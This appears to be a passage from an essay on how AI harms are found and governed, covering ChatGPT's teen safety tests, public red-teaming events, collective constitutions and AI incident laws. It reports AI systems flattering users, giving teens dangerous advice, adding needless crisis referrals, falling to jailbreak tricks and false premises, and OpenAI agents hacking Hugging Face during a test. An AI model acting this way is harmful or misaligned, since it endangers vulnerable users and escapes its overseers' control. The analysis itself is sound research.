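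After monitoring revealed a gap in its tests, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when it could not measure them exactly, and to consider letting volunteers try some updates early.

### Young people in crisis

Character.AI runs a platform where people talk to AI characters. Several families have sued the company, claiming their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Others claim its chatbots encouraged teenagers to be violent towards their own families, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an argument for stricter law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. These are allegations, and a death that follows heavy use of a chatbot may have had other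 causes.

In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but didn't say how much each had contributed. Accountability seems to have hurt the company, but bankruptcy hasn't in itself made its chatbots safer, and the platform was still running at the time of the announcement. It will close only if nobody makes a suitable offer for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to the technology at $20 million. There may also be little money left to pay the families, which is one of the conditions under which Shavell expected liability to work badly.

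OpenAI had known since Gretchen Krueger's tests in 2020 that its models could give dangerous replies about suicide. Adam Raine killed himself in April 2025, and that August the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT. Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and used 20 scripted prompts for each to ask about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, according to Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*. The group then repeated its questions on a larger scale and classified more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the chatbot typically warned against the risky activity but then gave a detailed plan for it.

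On 16 September 2025, about five months after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI announced new parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for under-18s. The company was under pressure from his parents' claims, the outside test and bad publicity, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Fairplay (2025), a children's advocacy group, responded the same day that calling something a teen version does not make it safe.

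Common Sense Media (2025), which reviews technology for families, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October, after the controls were introduced. A month later, another Common Sense Media (2025) assessment found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved at handling explicit talk of suicide, but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. Developers had apparently made the most progress on the failure that had most alarmed the public.

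A newer model is not necessarily safer. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate gave the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o, GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies and GPT-4o 52, according to an article shared by Patient Safety Learning. For example, GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note to a teenager's parents, which GPT-4o had refused to do. A difference of 11 replies in 120 could easily be due to chance, so the test is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse, though better evidence that it was not much safer.

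The Center for Countering Digital Hate also reported 20 pieces of harmful content to OpenAI through the route meant for ordinary users and got no response to 19 of them (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The sample is small, but the result resembles what happened to Allan Brooks when he wrote to the company's support team.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a fuller set of protective settings and filters that switch on when the company knows or suspects that a user is between 13 and 17. In the weeks before the launch, Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, had run a large test of ChatGPT on teenage accounts. It repeated the prompts after the launch and published the comparison in October as *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

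The mental health part of the test used 390 prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each reply contained. For the 201 prompts, the results were:

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
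|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| At least one crisis resource of any kind | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77 to 74 per cent amounts to about six prompts and could well be chance. The other changes were larger and varied greatly by subject. After the launch, the share of ChatGPT's replies that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression and rose from 4 to 58 per cent for drugs and alcohol. For suicide and self-harm, 88 per cent of replies offered some crisis resource both before and after the launch, below the institute's 95 per cent standard.

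ChatGPT also almost stopped asking questions. Before the launch, nearly all its replies to the 201 prompts contained at least one, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13 per cent did. The replies became shorter but harder to read, with the reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. But ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, when the experts thought none of the 30 needed one. Teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals may learn to ignore them.

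Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, and the institute's clinicians judged much of its advice sound. In one conversation, it refused to set a minimum calorie target for a girl with an eating disorder or to help her hide her habits from her mother, and repeatedly told her to see a doctor.

The comparison cannot prove that the new teen mode caused the changes because, as the institute acknowledges, OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would have helped separate the two explanations, since a change in the model would probably have affected the replies to those accounts too.

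It is also unclear whether OpenAI had found these faults before the launch. The institute credits the company with promising to publish tests for under-18s, but says OpenAI has released no safety data for individual features. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a legally required risk assessment would probably have caught the missing referrals. That is plausible, because a fault that affects a quarter of replies will show up within a few dozen prompts. The group says no federal law in the United States specifically requires such an assessment.

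### Alerts that did not reach parents

Parents who link their account to their teenager's are supposed to get an alert if the teenager seems to be in danger. The institute tested what triggers an alert by opening more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linking each to a parent account. Its testers played four characters, including a 14-year-old who was planning suicide and a 16-year-old who made herself vomit twice a day. The testers talked openly about the characters' problems for between five minutes and an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

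Alerts did arrive on two older accounts that testers had used for weeks. In July and August, testers used one account to send 541 prompts that psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource. It produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious message. After the launch, testers sent 251 such prompts from the other account, which also produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing those subjects. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

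OpenAI disputed this. It told the institute that alerts begin only about three hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and told the Associated Press that most of the testing might have finished before then, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not publish how many accounts were in each group.

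If 12 accounts had been linked for long enough and none produced an alert, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that alerts work no more than about 22 per cent of the time. If only six had been, the limit would rise to 39 per cent. Either rate would be poor for a system meant to warn of suicide. But the older accounts differed from the new ones in both the time since linking and the history of worrying messages, so the test can't establish which difference made the alerts work. The institute could settle this by linking new accounts, waiting a day and then starting the conversations.

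OpenAI's objection about the time since linking applies only to the alerts and would not explain why ChatGPT failed to mention a hotline or a doctor. It also does not excuse the company for not telling parents about the delay, which it mentioned on its help page only after the institute's test. OpenAI announced alerts for eating disorders on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September. In the meantime, parents who read the announcement could reasonably have believed that the alerts were already working.

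Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it reviews. This funding could give the organization a reason to be lenient, so it is not a reason to doubt the harsh verdict.

### Two outside tests that disagree

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its own test of ChatGPT's new protections. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the protections failed in 41 per cent of replies to simulated children, and in 82 per cent when the researchers used simple tricks to get round them. ChatGPT suggested ways to self-harm, named household items that could serve as poison and wrote a goodbye letter for a 13-year-old, and it almost never alerted parents.

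The two tests agree about the alerts but not about dangerous instructions. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm, and that its main failing was not connecting teenagers with help. The two groups may have used different prompts, settings or definitions of harm, and the campaigners deliberately tried to defeat the safeguards. Newsroom America's summary does not give the number of prompts or explain the campaigners' tricks, so it is hard to judge how often a real teenager would get dangerous instructions. For the same reason, the fall from over half in August 2025 to 41 per cent is not proof of progress.

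Both groups tested a product that was already in public use, but they used methods of predictive evaluation that OpenAI could have used before the launch. They wrote prompts, posed as children and counted bad replies. They found faults within weeks, without waiting for anyone to be harmed, though they did not measure how many real teenagers ChatGPT has hurt.

### Grok's sexualised images

From late 2025, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of real people. Newsroom America reports that by late November 2026, Virginia and Oregon had sued over sexualised images of children made with Grok.

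This kind of harm was foreseeable. The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who posted pornography with celebrities' faces in 2017. Because the harm depends little on context, a developer can learn a lot from a simple test before release, by asking the system to undress photographs of adults who have agreed to the test and counting how often it complies. Many countries forbid testers to create such images of children, but testers can still check whether the system refuses other requests to sexualise a real person.

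User feedback is much less likely to reveal this harm than it was to reveal GPT-4o's flattery. The person who asked for the picture got what he wanted and may well give it a thumbs-up. The woman in the picture may not know it exists until someone sends it to her, and a complaints route can help her only if it is open to people without an account. Even a company that changes its software within a day cannot recall pictures that people have already copied. Testing before release is therefore especially valuable here.

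### Comparing the cases

OpenAI's failures compare as follows:

| | GPT-4o's update | ChatGPT's replies to teenagers in crisis | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone foresee the harm? | Yes, OpenAI's staff had discussed flattery | Yes, an OpenAI researcher saw similar replies in 2020 | Critics doubted the protections when OpenAI announced them |
| Did OpenAI test for it? | No, though some testers felt uneasy | It tested replies about suicide, but published no data on the teen mode's features | It published no test |
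| Who noticed? | Users and staff | Families, then outside testers | Outside testers |
| How long did correction take? | About five days for the update, at least five months for the wider problem | About five months from Adam Raine's death to the announcement of parental controls, with referrals still missing in September 2026 | Still unreliable in November 2026, according to campaigners |
| What forced it? | Feedback and the company's own monitoring | Probably a mixture of legal claims, outside tests and publicity | So far, an outside test has led OpenAI to explain the delay on its help page |

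In these cases, people had foreseen the danger, at least in outline, but the developer either had no test for it or did not act on what it knew. This is some evidence against the idea that harm depends too much on context to predict. But earlier warnings are easy to find once something has gone wrong, and few people look for warnings about products that turned out to be safe.

A more basic problem with using these cases to judge prediction or monitoring is that they are well known because something went wrong. The public usually never hears about a fault that a test catches and the developer repairs before release. If monitoring catches a fault within an hour, journalists may have nothing to write about. Faults that nobody has noticed do not become case histories either.

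In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, one of which became notorious. The other four may have done less obvious harm, and the company may have stopped further updates that the public never saw, so this record does not show that its tests worked four times out of five. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need a list of every update a developer considered over several years, including those it blocked or changed after a test, and would have to follow each released update for the same length of time.

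## Participation by the public and affected communities

Users, families and outside testers noticed most of ChatGPT's failures, but OpenAI alone decided how to respond to them. Supporters of participatory governance want such people to share in these decisions. Participation can give people very different amounts of power. Patients might test a clinic's health chatbot for dangerous replies, answer a survey about how cautious it should be, or spend a weekend discussing that question with doctors. They might also hold a binding vote on whether the clinic can switch the chatbot on.

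The results of participation also vary. Participants may change their minds, a developer may change its model, or a company or government may change a decision. None of these changes guarantees that fewer people are harmed. For example, a patients' panel could persuade a clinic to add a warning, but the warning would not reduce harm if nobody read it.

### Lippmann and Dewey on what the public can do

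Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had worked on propaganda in the First World War, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) that modern life had become too complicated for citizens to govern directly. He thought they lacked the time and information to form a useful opinion on every public question. He wanted specialists to govern and the public to support or oppose them, chiefly by backing whoever upheld the rules.

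In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey accepted that finding out the facts takes expertise, but he thought experts who lost touch with ordinary people would not know which problems needed solving. He compared the public to the wearer of a shoe, who feels where it pinches, and experts to the shoemaker, who knows how to fix it. Dewey also thought that people with the same problem often don't realise they share it until they talk to each other.

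Both arguments apply to chatbots. Few patients can tell whether a developer has chosen the right reward signals, which supports Lippmann, but they can say that the advice was too frightening to follow, which supports Dewey. The dispute also helps distinguish two kinds of public feedback. Instrumental feedback helps a developer fix a system, as a bug report does. Deliberative feedback comes from people discussing what they want the system for and whether the right people control it. A company can collect a lot of instrumental feedback without allowing any deliberation.

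### Public red teaming

In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to get unwanted output from eight language models at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers. According to Shivaram's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (2023), the organisers wanted a more varied crowd than the convention usually attracts, so they recruited through community colleges and non-profit groups. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports that they flew in 220 students from 18 states. But they collected no demographic information, so nobody can say how varied the crowd was.

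One participant, Kelsey Davis, runs a technology company in Tulsa, Oklahoma. She asked a chatbot about blackface and got a sensible answer. She then posed as a white child who wanted to persuade her parents to let her attend a historically Black university. The chatbot suggested telling them that she could run fast and dance well.

Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today gives the share that succeeded for several kinds of fault:

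| What the contestant tried to make the chatbot do | Successful submissions |
|---|---|
| Get mathematics wrong | 76% |
| Give false geographical information | 61% |
| Give false legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrect for bias, for example by praising only minority groups | 40% |
| Say that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| Excuse a violation of human rights | 20% |

The contestants held more than 17,000 conversations and presumably submitted the ones they thought had worked, so these percentages are not base rates. The first figure means that the judges accepted about three-quarters of the claimed successes in mathematics. It is little help in estimating how often a chatbot gets a sum wrong.

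The event's most useful finding was that an ordinary question with a false assumption in it could mislead a chatbot. This worked much better than telling the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick that failed in all 580 attempts. When one contestant asked how Qatar's being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, concluded that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs. A patient who wrongly tells the health chatbot that his chest pain must be indigestion is unintentionally giving it the same kind of false assumption.

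It is unclear what the companies did with these findings. Shivaram reported that they would have several months to review the submissions and could then change their products. The published data do not identify the company behind each reply, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Outsiders therefore can't retest a particular company's model for the mistakes people found in it.

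The next year's event had a clearer process for acting on participants' findings. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports of flaws. A panel that included members of the model's safety team read the reports and decided whether the model's published documentation needed to change. Participants who showed that a change was needed shared $7,400.

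The panel sent most reports back at the first check. Many contained a single prompt that had got past the safeguards, which shows only that the model sometimes fails. The panel wanted evidence that the model failed on a whole class of prompts. Since the software logged every prompt and reply, participants could not hide the attempts that the safeguards had blocked. One security engineer found these demands frustrating at first, but he discussed them with the panel, learned to collect systematic evidence and won $2,350.

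The organisers had deliberately filled the documentation with claims that the model could not live up to, so violations were easier to find than they would be with an ordinary product. Even so, the reports led the panel to a real fault in the software. When OLMo's safety filter detected a harmful request, the software should have refused it outright. Instead, it told OLMo to refuse and let it answer again, which made the safeguards easier to get round. Participants had found the fault and the developer's own staff had ruled on it publicly, which is more accountability than the 2023 event offered.

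Image generators can produce disturbing pictures from innocent requests. A request for a horse asleep in ketchup, for example, may produce what looks like a dead horse in blood. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition, opened in July 2023, that collected such requests. The organisers advertised on X and on Kaggle, a website for data scientists, and held hackathons at universities such as Harvard. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted something. Web traffic suggests that 57.5 per cent of participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa.

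Fourteen professional raters then checked the submissions, with five assigned to each. Quaye and colleagues concede that the raters were probably much less varied than the participants. Five raters who had never come across an insult could therefore overrule a participant who recognised it as an insult to her own community.

The first round produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and images, which any developer can now use as a test. The competition used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. None of the paper's authors worked for the companies behind these models, so they could not repair the faults they published. They also did not measure whether anyone else had repaired them.

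### Testers with local knowledge

Some faults go unnoticed by most testers. About 70 people came to the 2023 event with Black Tech Street, a group that promotes Black economic development through technology in Tulsa. In 1921 a white mob attacked the city's Black district of Greenwood, killing many residents. One model blamed the massacre on a "Black mob", according to The Black Wall Street Times (2023). A tester who knew nothing about Tulsa might have accepted that answer. Much as in Dewey's example of the shoe, the people who noticed the fault were those insulted by it.

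Black Tech Street then held its own event in Greenwood in February 2024. The Black Wall Street Times (2024) reported beforehand that the group mainly wanted to attract Black residents who had little experience of AI or were worried about it. Black Tech Street's founder, Tyrance Billingsley II, hoped to show them how to use language models in their own jobs. The best measure of such an event is what the participants learned. The announcement did not mention any developer that had promised to act on what participants found.

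Professionals can also have the local knowledge that developers lack. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, run by Proof News and a research group at the Institute for Advanced Study, gathered more than 40 election officials, AI experts and journalists. The organisers chose the participants and included officials from both main US parties. Small teams tested five language models with questions that a voter might ask, and voted on the answers. In some teams everyone voted, but in one only the election officials did. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, report that most of the testers on a team rated the answer inaccurate in 51 per cent of 130 cases and harmful in 40 per cent.

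Four of the models wrote that people in Nevada had to register weeks before an election. Nevada's secretary of state, who was one of the testers, knew that voters there could register on election day. Google's Gemini replied that a majority-Black postcode in Philadelphia had no voting precinct, an answer the testers unanimously called harmful.

The sample was small and the questions were not random. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* adds that the results are not meant to predict how the models would perform in an election. Testers were also supposed to vote anonymously but voted aloud or by raising their hands, so some may have followed their teammates.

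Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used the version of its model for software developers, whereas its public chatbot mostly sent voters to official sources. That is a fair point about Meta's own chatbot, but other companies build products on the developer version, and voters may use those without knowing it. A few weeks after the test, Anthropic announced that some questions about elections would trigger a pop-up directing users to a voting website. The test may not have prompted this, since several companies were already planning for the election. The pop-up didn't appear in other companies' products that used the same model.

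### Public votes on a model's rules

People can also help write a model's rules before a developer trains it. Anthropic trains its models using a "constitution", a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to produce one.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race, and the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

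Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, and irrelevant statements, leaving 275. They treated "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because rewriting a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. This is true, but it shows that the method limited participants to asking for changes in the chatbot's behavior. They could not ask for a different kind of product or for the company to run it differently.

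The team then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a score:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees. If 86 per cent of each group agree, the score is 0.74. If 95 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B agree, the score is only 0.57. If group A is twice the size of group B, that is still 83 per cent of all voters. Statements were added to the public constitution in order of score, highest first, until it had as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own, which put the cut-off at about 0.72.

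The formula stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it also excludes any rule that matters enormously to a few people and irritates many others. A community that wanted special protection for its language, for instance, would have to persuade most members of both groups. This kind of vote is good at finding rules that nearly everyone can accept, but these often differ from the rules that the people at greatest risk need.

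Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well in tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively, while the other model refused to answer. None of the red-teaming exercises had measured a change in a model in this way.

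Only one model was trained on each constitution, so chance differences in training could explain part of the result. The team also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles. The bias scores come from a benchmark, so they do not show that anyone suffered less discrimination. Anthropic did use a little of the public's work in a product, adding a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in March 2024.

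OpenAI took a different approach to collecting opinions about its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible replies to each of at least five prompts and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and it agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time.

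The high average agreement offers limited reassurance. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that the AI model had earlier training on human preferences, which probably influenced how the model read the rules. The disagreements were also concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so the average overstates agreement on these subjects.

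OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), they clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants had supported allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but the staff rejected this because it could help someone target individuals on a large scale. Participants had also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and the staff postponed a decision on it.

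OpenAI may well have been right to reject what participants wanted on political content. They compared possible replies to one prompt at a time, and a persuasive message that looks harmless when sent to one voter can do harm when sent to a million, so following their preferences might have increased harm. But nobody explained this risk to them and asked again, and OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them either. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. However, the public has very little control, though some influence, when a company chooses the questions and can reject the answers.

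### Opinions before and after discussion

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. A separate group that answers both surveys without joining the discussion shows how far opinions would have changed anyway.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method for a forum on generative AI in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted that a chatbot could seem human and use past conversations to improve its replies, provided that users knew. Such results are useful because they show what people will tolerate once they have thought about it. The method would also have been a better way to settle OpenAI's question about political messages, because participants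 could have heard about mass targeting before they voted.

The forum had the same weakness as OpenAI's survey, since Meta was free to ignore the results. Lippmann might have approved, because the public expressed a view and the specialists still decided. To judge whether the forum mattered, an outsider would need to know what Meta had planned beforehand. A company could make this easy by publishing its intended policy before the forum and explaining afterwards why it did or did not change it.

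### Communities that can refuse

Participants have the most power when nobody can go ahead without their consent. Berman and colleagues use the Māori and Aboriginal Australian communities that want to manage their own language data as an example of incommensurable impacts. The example also illustrates this power, because a community that holds the recordings can refuse to hand them over, regardless of the results of a developer's survey.

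Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud, collected about 300 hours of speech, and built its own speech-recognition software. It kept control of the recordings and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, that lets others use the data only in ways that benefit Māori. In Australia, the Maiam nayri Wingara collective has set out similar principles for data about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, though they do not bind companies that have not agreed to them.

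Even a good licence covers only the community's own collection. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech-recognition model, on audio from the internet that included more than 1,000 hours of Māori, and Te Hiku objected that Māori had not consented. Community control can therefore do little about material that is already public, unless the law gives the community a right over that too.

Some laws outside AI give affected communities a right to consent. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. Under Indian law, the government needs the consent of 80 per cent of affected families before it can take land for a private company's project. In certain protected areas, the village assembly has to consent. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement, requires countries to obtain the informed consent of indigenous and local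 communities before anyone uses their traditional knowledge of genetic resources, such as medicinal plants. The communities must also receive a fair share of the benefits.

The Nagoya Protocol seems the closer model for language data, because a language, like knowledge of a plant, belongs to many people and is easy to copy. It would still leave open who may consent. A rule requiring 80 per cent consent works for land because officials can draw a boundary and list the families inside it. It would be harder to apply to a language, whose speakers may live on several continents and disagree with their elders.

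Hollywood's writers won binding limits on AI by striking. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America stopped work for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the resulting agreement, studios could not require a writer to use AI and had to tell writers when material they were given was AI-generated. AI-generated text also could not count as source material, because a studio could otherwise have produced a poor first draft with a chatbot and paid a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed.

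The guild could enforce these limits like the rest of the contract, by filing a grievance and taking the studio to arbitration. But someone has to discover the breach first, and a producer who gives a writer AI-generated ideas without disclosing their source may leave no trace. There seems to be no public count of complaints or rulings under the AI clauses. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the studios have followed the clauses or merely avoided detection.

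The agreement also bound only the studios. It left unresolved whether anyone could train AI on the writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that this was forbidden. In a December 2024 letter, the guild urged the studios, which own most of the copyrights, to take legal action against technology companies that had used the scripts. The writers had won limits from the studios because the studios needed their work. They had no such leverage over the technology companies, and patients would have little over the maker of a health chatbot.

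### Who takes part and who pays for it

Critics often complain that participants do not represent the public, but how much this matters depends on the task. A developer needs only one person who knows the history to find out whether a model blames the wrong people for the Tulsa massacre, but it needs a representative sample to find out what rules Americans would accept. A random sample of 1,000 people would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but would include only about ten members of a community that makes up 1 per cent of the population. To hear from that community, it would be better to go to its members directly than to run a larger national survey, which would be expensive.

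Participation also takes time, and the people asked to give it are often those with the most to lose. At the 2024 DEF CON event, the security engineer won almost a third of all the prize money. If the other 494 participants had shared the rest equally, each would have received about $10 for up to two days' work. Prizes suit professionals who enjoy the contest, but patients testing a health chatbot should probably be paid by the hour, whether or not they find a fault. The work can also be unpleasant. Quaye and colleagues gave participants advice and resources for dealing with upsetting pictures, and used paid raters for checking because they thought it would be unethical to require volunteers to do it.

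The panel that reads the reports also has limited time. McGregor and colleagues compare each of their 200 reports to a small scientific paper that needs peer review. They suggest giving participants a reputation score based on their past reports, which would save the panel a lot of work. But it could also filter out the newcomers that public exercises are supposed to attract, such as a patient with one important complaint and no record of successful reports. A clinic could avoid this by having a nurse help patients write up what went wrong, much as staff at the 2024 event coached the hackers.

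A harder problem is that developers sell one model all over the world, while Huang and colleagues asked only Americans and OpenAI's participants all read English. McGregor and colleagues write that their panel often had to make judgement calls about what was harmful, and that cultural differences made this harder, since a picture of a religious figure may be taboo in one culture and welcome in another. A developer can let different places have different rules, and OpenAI says that future work might define several sets of defaults. This suits questions of taste and custom but not dangers that cross borders, since a model that helps with a biological weapon in one country is a threat to all countries.

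Participation is easier to organise around an application than around a general-purpose model. A clinic's patients are a definite group, they share an interest in its chatbot, and the clinic can change the chatbot's instructions without retraining the model. This supports Berman and colleagues' view that governance should start from where people use a system. The clinic also needs enough control over the product to carry out what its patients decide, which a contract with the developer may not allow.

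### Whether participation has reduced harm

None of these studies measured a fall in harm, and none compared what happened to the people affected with what would have happened otherwise. The lower bias scores of the model trained on the public constitution come closest, but a benchmark doesn't measure how a model treats real people. The red-teaming exercises counted faults, the surveys and forums recorded opinions, and the writers' agreement changed what studios were allowed to do.

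A randomized trial could test whether patient participation reduces the harms of a health chatbot. Forty clinics could adopt the same chatbot, and a random half could each set up a paid panel of patients with the power to change its instructions. At the other clinics, staff would make those decisions. After a year, researchers could compare how many emergencies the chatbots had missed and how many patients had come to hospital too late. A third group of clinics, whose panels could only advise, would show whether the power to decide made a difference beyond the advice.

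Participation can reduce harm, but Jauhar and colleagues also defend it as a matter of fairness, because people should have a say in systems that heavily affect their lives. On this view, a community may reasonably keep its recordings to itself and accept worse speech recognition as a result. Researchers who counted only recognition errors would record that as a harm, even though the community had chosen it.

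## Legal duties, audits and lawsuits

A clinic's patients can change its chatbot only if the clinic or the developer lets them, but a government can force a developer to act. Recent AI laws mostly require a company both to assess its system before release and to report serious failures afterwards. The laws differ considerably in which harms they cover, and they are so new that hardly anyone has measured their effects.

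### Duties before and after release

The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device, and on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT. A company that sells a high-risk system must look for foreseeable risks, test for them and reduce them. Public bodies that use such a system must write down, before first use, whom it could harm and what they will do if it does.

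Three American states have passed laws that apply mainly to the largest developers. California's SB 53, for example, puts its main duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | Before release | After release | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Risk management, testing and sometimes an impact assessment | Monitoring plan and incident reports | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
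| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Evaluation, red teaming and risk reduction | Incident reports, within 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
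| Illinois's SB 315 | Published safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports and yearly independent audits | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The postponement comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. If the health chatbot counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, its maker has until 2 August 2028 to comply. A chatbot already on sale by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption may not last long for most chatbots because they change so often.

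The Omnibus postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. It does not formally postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reports, but those articles apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice the delay probably affects monitoring as much as prediction.

The delay did not apply to the duties for general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code requires a first report within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident, then updates and a final report. Companies had done much less voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at Meta and found none.

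The Omnibus also strengthens enforcement. Where one company makes both the model and the product, the European Commission's AI Office will usually be the product's only supervisor. Its officials can enter the company's premises, copy its records and demand access to its systems. A company can face penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate.

### Incidents that fall outside the law

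A deadline is useful only if the law covers the incident. In the EU, a single death can count as a serious incident, even if the AI caused it only indirectly. California's much narrower definition covers death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and some cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a risk is catastrophic only if it could cause fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

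If a health chatbot told a man having a heart attack to go to bed and he died, California's SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report it. The law also wouldn't normally require a report about a teenager's suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. New York requires reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but a shorter deadline doesn't help with harms that developers don't have to report.

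The law's first public test came in the summer of 2026. During an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it.

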